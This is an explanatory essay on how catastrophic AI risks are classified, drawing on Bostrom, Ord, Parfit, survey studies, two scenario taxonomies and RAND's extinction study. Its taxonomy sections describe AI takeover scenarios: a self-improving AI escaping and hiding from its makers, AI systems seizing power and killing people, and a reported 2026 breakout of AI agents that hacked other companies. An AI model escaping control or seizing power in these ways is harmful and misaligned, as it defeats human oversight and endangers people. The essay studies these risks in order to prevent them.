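# Classifying catastrophic AI risks by scale of harm and by effect on humanity's capacity to respond

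## Why it matters whether a catastrophe kills many people, nearly everyone or everyone

Catastrophic AI risks are ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause very large harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, sorts them by cause: people may misuse an AI system, a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend, or the spread of AI through society may do damage that nobody chose. A classification also has to say how bad the result would be, because "catastrophe" covers very different events. A disaster that kills a million people leaves more than eight billion others to treat the injured, find out what went wrong and stop it happening again, while one that kills everyone leaves nobody to do so. Some outcomes in between are harder to classify, such as a few survivors with no industry, or a whole population alive but unable to change its circumstances. Moral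 philosophers developed most of the terms for distinguishing these outcomes, at first with nuclear war in mind.

### Five overlapping terms

A *catastrophe* is an event that causes very large harm. Authors choose different thresholds, from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions, and laws and company policies set their own. Grey and Segerie reserve the word for widespread events that affect about a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery. One of their historical examples is the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Civilisation survived, people kept control of their affairs, and the population grew back.

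*Human extinction* means that no living humans remain. It can happen without any killing or collapse. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone accepts this and lives a long life, and human history ends when the last person dies.

*Civilisational collapse* is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, industry and knowledge that sustain modern society, in which some people survive. A nuclear war might destroy all three but leave villages of farmers whose descendants rebuild over several centuries. Civilisation would have collapsed, but humanity would not have died out or lost its future.

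*Permanent disempowerment* leaves people alive but with no meaningful influence over their collective future ever again. For example, AI systems could run a prosperous world without killing anyone, keep the power stations working and everyone fed and healthy, but never again let a human decision overrule theirs.

*Existential catastrophe* is the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. Most extinctions would qualify, and so would many cases of permanent disempowerment. But an existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction or disempowerment. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes "plateauing", in which technology and society level off slightly above where they are now and stay there for as long as humans last. This involves no deaths, no collapse and no loss of self-government.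 Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be an existential catastrophe. Humans might evolve into another species, or give way to successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, and whatever made the human future valuable could continue.

### Bostrom's definition and his two grids

Most later writers start from the definition in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), where an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom places such risks among more familiar ones on a grid of scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare, and is either *endurable* or *terminal*. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find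 ways to cope, while a terminal harm annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

The bottom row surprises people because Bostrom puts a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style empire in the endurable column. He reasons that humanity could eventually recover from either, but says explicitly that this does not make them acceptable. AI was already on his list of dangers in 2002. Among the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, he ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" (an AI far beyond human ability, with the wrong goals) fourth in a rough order of likelihood, which he offered mainly to start a discussion.

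The 2013 grid has more levels. Severity, the new name for intensity, runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. Scope gains two levels above global: trans-generational, for harms that last many generations, and pan-generational, for harms that reach all or almost all generations. Existential risks are both crushing and pan-generational. The most important change is that duration now has its own levels, whereas in 2002 "terminal" covered both how badly people fare and whether they can ever recover. A war that kills most of humanity, with full recovery after ten generations, now falls just short of an existential risk.

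Bostrom distinguishes four classes of existential risk. The first is extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which means close to the highest attainable productivity and control over nature. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in an irreparably bad form. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. He considers the last three comparable in seriousness to extinction. That judgement depends heavily on the value of technological maturity, and a reader who would be content with a billion years of roughly the present world has little reason to share it.

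The grid is also too coarse to distinguish between the catastrophes that matter here. Extinction and an everlasting dictatorship share a cell, though a dictatorship leaves people who might resist. A global disaster that kills a tenth of humanity can share a cell with one that kills nine tenths. Neither grid has an axis for what people could do about the harm while it is happening.

### Ord's three outcomes

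The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shortened both the definition and the list. He defines an existential catastrophe, in the wording Greaves gives, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but fixed in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord gave examples of the last two to the interviewer Andy Fitch. A disaster might ruin civilisation and the environment so thoroughly that people remain foragers for ever, or a totalitarian regime might take over the whole planet and hold everyone in what he calls "a world in chains".

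Disempowerment that leaves people prosperous does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. Ord compares people living beneath more capable AI to chimpanzees, an intelligent species that is nonetheless at the mercy of humans. His description of dystopia requires a future with "little or no value". Whether this future meets that description depends on how the AI behaves and how much self-government is worth in itself.

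"Unrecoverable" is hard to define. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out but has about a 1% chance of falling. If "potential" means the best future still possible, this regime has destroyed none of it, which seems plainly wrong. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as a very large drop in expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Under this definition, a loss can count as existential if it is very probably permanent. The change hardly matters for extinction, but it matters a lot for collapse and disempowerment, because someone living through the first years of either could not know whether it would last.

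### Parfit's comparison

The usual argument that killing everyone is much worse than killing nearly everyone comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, in a passage that Bostrom reproduces. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and 99%, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

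Parfit argues that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because survivors could continue civilisation's history. He holds this even though, with eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion and killing everyone would add only 80 million. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If its possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

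Bostrom calculates that a billion people living sustainably on Earth for a billion years would live 10^18 years in total, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. On that estimate, the second step, from killing nearly everyone to killing everyone, would lose more than a million times as many lives as the first.

Parfit's argument assumes that the surviving 1% would recover. Suppose they recover with probability *r*, and that the whole long future is lost if they don't. Let *F* be the value of that future and *N* the value of everyone now alive. The expected loss from killing the first 99% is then 0.99*N* + (1 − *r*)*F*, and the expected loss from killing the remaining 1% is 0.01*N* + *rF*. When *F* is vastly larger than *N*, the second loss is larger only if *r* is above roughly one half. A reader can therefore accept Parfit's ethics and still reject his conclusion if they doubt that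 80 million scattered survivors would rebuild.

Bostrom expects that even a complete collapse would probably end in rebuilding, and he asks anyone who proposes a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would fail. Grey and Segerie likewise call unrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable. Assuming recovery seems a fair default after a war or a plague, which eventually ends, but it is a weaker default when the cause stays active and works against the survivors, as a hostile AI system might.

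### The reply from people who exist

Parfit's reasoning gives weight to people who would have lived if humanity had not died out, which some philosophers refuse to do. On the view that Parfit calls the Narrow Telic Principle, one outcome cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for everyone it kills, but on this view it is not worse for people who are never born, because they do not exist to miss their lives. The second step in Parfit's comparison then adds only 80 million deaths. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Someone who holds the narrow view objects to the process but finds nothing further to regret in the state.

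Parfit thought this mistaken, though not obviously so. In one of his counterexamples, a woman named Clare can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But waiting would not benefit the first child, who would never exist, so the narrow principle gives her no reason to wait. The same problem arises on a larger scale with a cheap energy policy that causes lethal floods and heat waves in later centuries. The policy also changes which people meet and which children they have, so its eventual victims would not have existed without it, and it is worse for none of them.

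This is a strong argument against the principle as stated, but a weaker one for the importance of extinction, because in Clare's case one child is born either way. Someone can agree that it would be better for happier people to exist than less happy ones and still deny that it would be better for more people to exist than fewer. Parfit treats these as separate questions and concedes that the question about the number of people is harder.

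Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a version that uses this gap. Roberts is responding to Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts agrees that people who will never exist still matter morally and that existence would have benefited them, but argues that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against an outcome in which the child exists, but a happy child's absence does not count against an outcome in which the child never exists. Roberts gives the example of a third child who was never born. Parents owe a great deal to the children they have, but they had no obligation to anyone to have them. Applied to humanity as a whole, Roberts's view implies that extinction, all else equal, makes things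 neither better nor worse.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) reply to a related argument from contractualism, the theories on which morality consists of principles that people could justify to one another. They use Parfit's late idea that coming into existence can be good for someone without being *better* for them than never existing. If that is right, possible people could have a claim to exist, though not necessarily one equivalent to the claims of people already alive.

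None of these positions is clearly best, and the choice among them can change both the ranking of outcomes and how much worse one is than another. Extinction ranks lower under Roberts's rule, but a lasting dystopia need not, because the people born into it exist and their losses can count. Greaves similarly observes that some people doubt extinction would be so terrible, whether because they hold views like these, give priority to reducing suffering, or are concerned about what humans do to other animals, but are still likely to call a permanent totalitarian takeover an existential catastrophe. Other reasons to care about extinction do not depend on adding up future lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen mentions the view that humanity is itself valuable and worth conserving as such.

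### What the public thinks

Parfit guessed that most people would find the first step larger. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They had already found that 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad, so most were not indifferent to it. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five groups. The control group read about three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, and dropped the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who put them in the expected order then said which of the two differences was greater.

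Of the 213 people in the control group who reached the second question, 50 chose the step to extinction. Four other groups saw altered versions. One read about zebras instead of people. Another read about a catastrophe that made people sterile but killed nobody. A third was reminded to consider long-term consequences and told that survivors might recover, while extinction would leave no future. The fourth read that humanity, unless it died out, would have a very long future better than today "in every conceivable way". The team repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

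| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who judged the second difference, from 80% to 100%, to be the greater.*

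Parfit guessed correctly. The variations suggest that people focus on the victims, since fewer gave the answer he predicted when the victims were zebras or when people were sterilised rather than killed (though the US sterilisation result fell just short of statistical significance). People also tend not to think about the far future until somebody brings it up. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more reflection might move people towards Parfit's view. They may be right, but the reminder about the far future is close to a statement of his argument, and even then only half of the British group and two fifths of the American one agreed with him. The very good future variation also stipulates that humanity recovers fully and that everything afterwards turns out well. Large majorities agreed with Parfit under those assumptions, but neither is guaranteed in a real catastrophe.

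### Probability times severity

Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the probability of an event by its severity and compares the products. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is better than the certainty of saving one, because it saves 100 lives on average. Insurers can price house fires this way because there are many similar fires, and insurers can see from their accounts that an estimate was wrong in time to correct it.

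People do not seem to reason this way about extinction. In one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. In China the medians were 15% and 40%. In an experiment with 568 Americans, the researchers then gave some participants a short course in multiplying likelihood by stakes, but it did not change the priority they gave to extinction.

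This may not be a mistake, because both probability and severity are hard to handle when the outcome is extinction. Severity depends on whose lives are counted. Using his figure of 10^16 lives, Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Somebody who counts only the eight billion people now alive would value the same cut at 80 lives. This difference doesn't rest on any disagreement about facts, so no measurement could resolve it. Bostrom also gives much larger figures for futures in which minds run on computers, and with those the product of probability and severity outweighs every other human concern at almost any probability. His own advice is more moderate than this arithmetic. He proposes maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which he calls at best a rule of thumb.

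The probability of an existential catastrophe is also hard to estimate. Ord told Fitch that establishing even a one percent chance might take a thousand trials, with ten or so occurrences among them. No such record can exist for existential catastrophes, because the first would rule out any further trials. Humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years is some reassurance about asteroids and volcanoes, as Bostrom notes, but it is little evidence about technologies that did not exist for most of that time. Estimates therefore depend on judgement from indirect evidence, which Ord admits is less certain and less familiar to scientists.

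Very small estimates have a further weakness. Suppose an analysis *A* concludes that a disaster *X* is extremely unlikely. The overall probability also has to allow for *A* being wrong:

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a crucial flaw, and when it does, the real risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. These numbers are invented, but the structure of the argument is Bostrom's, and it applies most strongly to new technologies that few people understand well.

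Someone who misjudges the risk of a house fire may lose a house but can learn from the mistake. Bostrom argues that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it is unworkable for existential risks, and that societies must act on foresight and accept the sacrifices this requires in advance. Ord agrees, but he raised a worry with Fitch: institutions that believe they must not fail even once may overreach and shrink humanity's future in a different way without anyone noticing.

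## Two catalogues of routes, sorted by AI capability and by who intends to kill

Bostrom's grids and Ord's three outcomes describe where humanity might end up, but not how it would get there. Anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe also needs a list of routes to catastrophe and a way to check it for gaps. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger group routes by how capable the AI is at the time, while Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman group them by who, if anyone, intends to kill.

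### A grid of capability and agency

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, complained that public debate focused on two extremes, AI taking people's jobs and a superintelligent "paperclip maximiser" with an arbitrary goal turning the whole world, people included, into paperclips. They tried to list the other possibilities as well, reasoning that people can't assess a possibility until someone has written it down. They counted only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, and listed several dozen scenarios.

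The rows of their grid are stages of AI development. *Narrow AI* does one kind of task, perhaps better than any person, but cannot improve itself. *Young AI* is at or slightly above human level and improves itself, and at some point it turns against its makers, escapes and hides. *Mature AI* has taken over the Earth. The columns are kinds of agency: a person who makes a mistake, a terrorist, a company owner who accepts a small chance of disaster for profit, an AI with faults or bad goals, several parties caught in an arms race, or nobody. The axes were chosen for practical reasons. Capability rises with time, so the row gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, and the column suggests whose behaviour to change.

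| Stage | Human mistakes or malice | The AI's faults or goals | Many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Companies adopt untested systems too early | Ransomware that improves itself | An automated economy grows without people |
| Young | A malicious group uses AI for global blackmail | An AI kills people to secure power | Robots replace humans |
| Mature | Somebody builds an AI to be evil | A paperclip maximiser, or an AI that stops working | A cold war between two AIs |

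*Selected entries, with most of the original ten columns merged into three.*

Turchin and Denkenberger claim that different catastrophes dominate at each level of AI capability, so no single safety method will be enough. Narrow AI depends on people, and its danger comes from how they use it and from how much of society runs on computers. Food, heating and medicine increasingly depend on machines, so a widespread failure could bring down civilisation even if the software responsible were not very intelligent. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help with these dangers.

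A young AI is dangerous because it has to act quickly, before its owners can switch it off or a rival can overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI and will succeed at an even rate over two years, which would leave about seven days between one success and the next. With only a week's lead, an AI would have no time to find an elegant way of securing its position, so they expect it to choose something simple and brutal. Its ultimate goals would hardly matter at this stage, since a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximiser would both have to survive first. They suggest that an AI with much better technology could probably take over without killing anyone, so greater capability could lead to fewer deaths.

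After an AI takes over, the harm it does depends heavily on its goals. An indifferent AI might wreck the Earth as a side effect of engineering in space, and one that measured human happiness by counting smiles might fill the universe with pictures of smiling faces. A mature AI could also do enormous harm by halting, because everything it ran would stop too. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Alan Turing's halting problem to argue that nobody can predict whether an AI will halt, but this overstates Turing's result. He proved that no single method can settle the question for every possible program, but programmers can still prove that some particular programs will keep running.

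The 2018 paper also gives only weak support for its claim that certain kinds of catastrophe dominate at certain levels of AI capability. Showing this would require knowing how likely each kind is, and the paper leaves relative probabilities to future work. (It does include a guess that the danger peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI, or a group of them, takes over.) So far it shows only that each level has different conceivable examples. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), points out that the same type of risk can arise at very different stages. People might prevent the misuse of AGI for years and then fail when the technology, the institutions or the people involved change. The 2018 grid supports this point, since it lists malicious humans at all three levels.

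The length of the list also doesn't prove that safety needs many solutions. One scenario might account for nearly all the probability, and splitting a scenario in two lengthens the list without increasing the total risk.

Turchin and Denkenberger also say that their grid helped them identify risks that others had overlooked. The risks they call "new or underexplored" include bioterrorists' use of narrow AI, the threats from young AI and the halting of a mature one. They also say that other researchers had neglected wars between AIs because those researchers expected a single AI to win outright. A grid can help with this kind of search because readers can ask what might go in an empty cell. But much of this grid is empty, and they do not explain which combinations are impossible and which they have not filled in.

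### The stages in 2026

Turchin and Denkenberger's timetable already looks slow. They took their dates from a 2017 survey in which researchers expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks in about 45 years, and they placed the takeover stage around 2100. As recently as 2025, AI systems were struggling with high-school mathematics competition problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). By May 2026, OpenAI had used AI to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a result that many regard as good enough for the top mathematics journals.

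The order of the stages is a bigger problem than a wrong date, which is easy to correct. In the 2018 grid, AI stays narrow until it becomes general, and self-improvement then carries it far beyond humans, perhaps within weeks. In 2026, the same general-purpose models can prove theorems, write software and find security flaws, which makes them much broader than narrow AI, but nothing like the grid's sudden takeover has followed.

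AIs have also escaped earlier than in Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 sequence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an update published a year after the book of that name, report that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They are not neutral, since the book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but the events they describe do not match that sequence, in which a single AI improves itself, rebels, escapes and hides while it prepares to take over. The 2026 agents worked in successive swarms that came and went over the summer. An escape therefore no longer indicates that an AI has reached a particular level of capability.

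The 2018 analysis argued that AI well short of superintelligence could do serious damage, and that research on giving a superintelligence the right goals would not address this risk. That part of the analysis seems more important now than when it was written.

### A tree of intentions

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans. Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Tsimerman is a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then announced a move to OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026). The two had noticed that people who hear that AI could cause human extinction often reply "But how?", and they hoped that a set of plausible answers would build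 public support for prevention.

Their decision tree classifies an omnicide by whether there was an intent to kill and, if there was, by who held it. Each class comes with a fictional story.

| Question, in order | Class if the answer is yes | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Did it happen without any intent to kill? | Unintentional | Machines come to dominate the economy and politics, farming gives way to infrastructure for machines, and most people starve. |
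| Did a state intend to kill? | Intentional, by states | Rival countries automate their defences and their rules for retaliation, and clashes escalate into a world war that their leaders cannot stop. |
| Did another institution intend to kill? | Intentional, by institutions | Robotics companies become powerful enough to fight governments, and one of them launches a desperate attack that kills most of humanity. |
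| Did individuals intend to kill? | Intentional, by individuals | Small groups who want humanity to end plan an attack with the help of AI and carry it out. |
| Did an AI intend to kill? | Intentional, by AI | AI systems seize power, win a war with the help of human supporters, and kill the survivors once their economy no longer needs people. |

Critch and Tsimerman's five classes are meant to cover every case. Either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. If somebody did, the intent belonged to an AI or to humans, who act through states, through other institutions or on their own account. This second step covers every case only if the labels are read broadly, because Critch and Tsimerman describe the "individuals" as a relatively small group, which leaves no obvious class for a mass movement of millions with no formal organisation.

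Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if somebody sets out to kill some people and almost everyone dies as a result, even if nobody wanted everyone dead. They compare this to transferred intent, a doctrine in criminal law. When a murderer means to kill one person and kills a crowd in the process, the law can treat every death as murder rather than manslaughter.

Transferred intent makes a big difference to how cases are classified. In the story about states, governments want to deter and defeat their enemies, but none wants to end the human race. Without transferred intent, the result would count as unintentional and be in the same category as an economy that gradually stops feeding people. Critch and Tsimerman seem right to separate the two, because preventing a war takes very different measures from regulating an economy.

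An omnicide can still fit several classes. For example, a state and a terrorist group might both intend to kill people and both contribute to the disaster. Critch and Tsimerman make the classes mutually exclusive by putting each case in the earliest class that fits, so this one would go under states. AI comes last, so an omnicide belongs to the AI class only if no human intent to kill lay behind it. The number of cases in that class would therefore understate how often an AI had intended to kill.

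Their own stories don't fit the rule neatly. In the story about AI, a large part of humanity dies in a war between people who accept the AI systems as their government and people who refuse. Those people certainly intended to kill, so a strict reader could move the story to an earlier class, even though the AI systems deliberately kill everyone who is left. In the story about institutions, governments attack the companies with military force, so the story could be classed under states. Even in the story about unintentional harm, machines kill violent protesters "as pests".

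Critch and Tsimerman could reply that these killings did not cause the omnicide, or were not its main cause. But the classification would then depend on a judgement about causes, and they give no method for making it. Turchin and Denkenberger have the same difficulty with their columns. They observe that an accident usually combines errors by regulators, managers, programmers and operators, and they recommend focusing on the main contributor. This assumes that investigators can agree on who that was.

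### Other ways to sort by cause

A classification can cover every case and still be useless. In *TASRA*, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) give the example of sorting all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

Their own taxonomy covers harm to whole societies, from widespread distrust to human extinction, and sorts it by who is accountable. They borrow their method from safety engineers, who draw "fault trees" that branch at each step into every logical possibility. Five of their six types involve a technology with an identifiable creator. The technology may have a bigger effect than expected, it may have a worse effect than expected, it may do harm that its creator does not care about, criminals may turn it into a weapon, or states may do so.

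The remaining type, in which nobody in particular is responsible, is also a hedge in case the other five missed something. Critch and Russell's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market. People reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful. In their fictional version, fully automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need human workers or customers, and gradually use up the land, water and air that people need. The unintentional story of 2025 follows much the same course.

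The 2025 tree drops a useful distinction between harm that a company knowingly causes and harm that it causes by mistake. If a company knew that its product harmed people but carried on because it was profitable, and almost everyone died, Critch and Tsimerman would class the result as unintentional because the company didn't intend to kill. Critch and Russell separate the two cases, as a regulator would want to. However, the 2025 tree has a class for AI systems that themselves intend to kill, whereas the 2023 types depend mainly on what the technology's creators intended.

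Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, do not try to give each catastrophe a single class. They describe four sources of risk, each with its own kind of cause:

- malicious use, which is intentional
- AI races, a structural cause, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them
- organisational risks, which lead to accidents
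- rogue AIs, where the cause is internal to the AI

One catastrophe can involve several of the four sources. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a race that leads a company to spend less on information security, after which one of its AI systems leaks to someone with malicious intent. If that person used the system to kill almost everyone, Critch and Tsimerman would classify the event under individuals, with no mention of the race or the lax security. Yet the race and the lax security may be easier to change than the person's intent, because a government can set security standards for a few AI companies more easily than it can find every person who might want to kill. The overlapping sources therefore seem more useful than the exclusive classes for deciding what to do before a catastrophe. They are less useful for checking that a list is complete, since Hendrycks and colleagues offer no logical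 argument that the four sources cover everything.

### Missing probabilities

Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate how likely any of their five classes is. Critch did so for two related routes in a 2024 post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Critch gave a 44% probability to extinction through a gradual automation of industry between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade, and another 35% to extinction from a loss of control. In a reply to a reader of the post, Critch explained that the second figure covers any extinction caused by a loss of control, and the first covers only extinctions through automation without one. This is a first-match rule again, and reversing the order could change both numbers even if Critch's view of the future stayed the same.

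These are one researcher's judgements, and other people would put very different numbers on the same branches. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents a tree of threat pathways where readers can enter their own probability for each pathway and see how much their overall estimate depends on each assumption. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) instead sorts the ways humanity might avoid destruction, such as a ban on AI research or a reliable means of detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and uses them to make rough estimates of the probability of doom.

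### Whether intent shows who survives

Intent is a poor guide to what would be left after a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, almost everyone dies even though nobody hopes for the end of the world.

Their classes can hardly differ in severity, because an event has to kill all or almost all humans to qualify. But that includes both extinction and near-extinction, the distinction Parfit thought mattered most. The story about AI ends with the killing of everyone who remains. The war between states kills almost everyone, and the robotics company's attack kills "most humans" after the company has tried to protect its own employees. Critch and Tsimerman do not sort by who survives, although a few thousand survivors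 with a working robotics industry would have very different prospects from scattered survivors of a war that machines are still fighting.

Critch and Tsimerman also have no class for permanent disempowerment, although two of their stories include a stage resembling it. In the unintentional story, people lose their economic and political power before the food runs out. In the story about AI, the war's survivors lead pleasant lives under AI rule until the AI systems no longer need them. If either story had ended there, it would not have been an omnicide. They cite work on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human control over politics, the economy and culture, but only as related reading.

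Critch and Tsimerman also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. They argue that killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. Parfit's last generation, who live for a thousand years and have no children, would fall outside the tree. Critch and Tsimerman fairly call it a tautology that human survival requires preventing all five kinds of omnicide, but preventing all five would not guarantee survival.

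Turchin and Denkenberger blur the outcomes differently, by defining catastrophe as either extinction or the end of civilisation, which puts worlds with and without survivors in the same category. Some of their scenarios involve neither. For example, an AI might leave for space and forbid humans to follow, in which case people could go on living much as they do now, or it might look after people so thoroughly that they lived like pets. The grid also includes unemployment, although they exclude it from their subject. They rate severity on a separate colour-coded scale, but the grid doesn't show how many people would survive each scenario.

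Intent offers one clue about recovery. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast a power-seeking AI with an oil spill, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the attempt. Survivors of a deliberate attack may likewise face an enemy who is still trying to kill them. But whether the cause is still active matters at least as much as intent. In the unintentional story, nobody sets out to exterminate humanity, but the automated economy would keep taking over the farmland that survivors need. Terrorists who die in their own attack, by contrast, can do nothing more to the survivors.

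## RAND's test of whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The paper considers only the death of the whole species, excluding societal collapse and disasters that kill billions but leave survivors. Parfit had asked how much worse it is to kill everyone than nearly everyone, while the RAND researchers asked whether AI could kill everyone.

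Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, and they started out sceptical. Vermeer considered pandemics and nuclear war more real dangers than "AI doom". The team also doubted that forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, help anyone make policy or reduce risk. They decided instead to work out in detail how AI could cause human extinction.

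### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

RAND's researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". One convincing scenario would disprove it. They expected the hypothesis to hold because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

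The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario with a one in five chance of killing everyone would be an appalling danger, but the hypothesis would survive because the threat would not be conclusive. The opposite hypothesis, that nobody can conclusively show AI *not* to be an extinction threat, would also have survived, because the team could not rule the threat out. The hypothesis's survival is therefore weak evidence of how likely extinction is. The study is more informative about what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone.

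The team asked whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try. The chance that AI causes extinction can be written as

P(extinction) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) + P(no attempt) × P(extinction | no attempt)

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon focused on P(success | attempt), the probability that an attempt to kill everyone would succeed, and judged it qualitatively. Assuming an attempt let them avoid the long dispute about what goals advanced AI systems will have. The approach also applies whether an AI develops the aim by itself or a person gives it one. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to human survival, rejects most of the study's conclusions but agrees for this reason that capabilities are the right thing to examine.

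### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

The team considered three means of killing often regarded as existential threats. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even a war that used every existing warhead would leave survivors, because people live in too many places and some farmland would stay usable.

RAND's researchers could not decide whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk. An engineered pandemic might come close to killing everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and to kill everyone, an AI would have to find a way to reach them.

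Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive an acceleration of ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles, but deliberate heating could in principle leave them nowhere to go. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's description of this as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team kept the hypothesis only because it could not see what AI would contribute. That is reassuring about AI, but people might attempt geoengineering without its help.

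Simple arithmetic explains much of the team's confidence in human survival. If a disease infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99% of them, the number left would be

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population. A disaster would have to kill 99.9999% of people to leave only 8,000 alive. Even one that was by far the worst in history could leave many more survivors than that.

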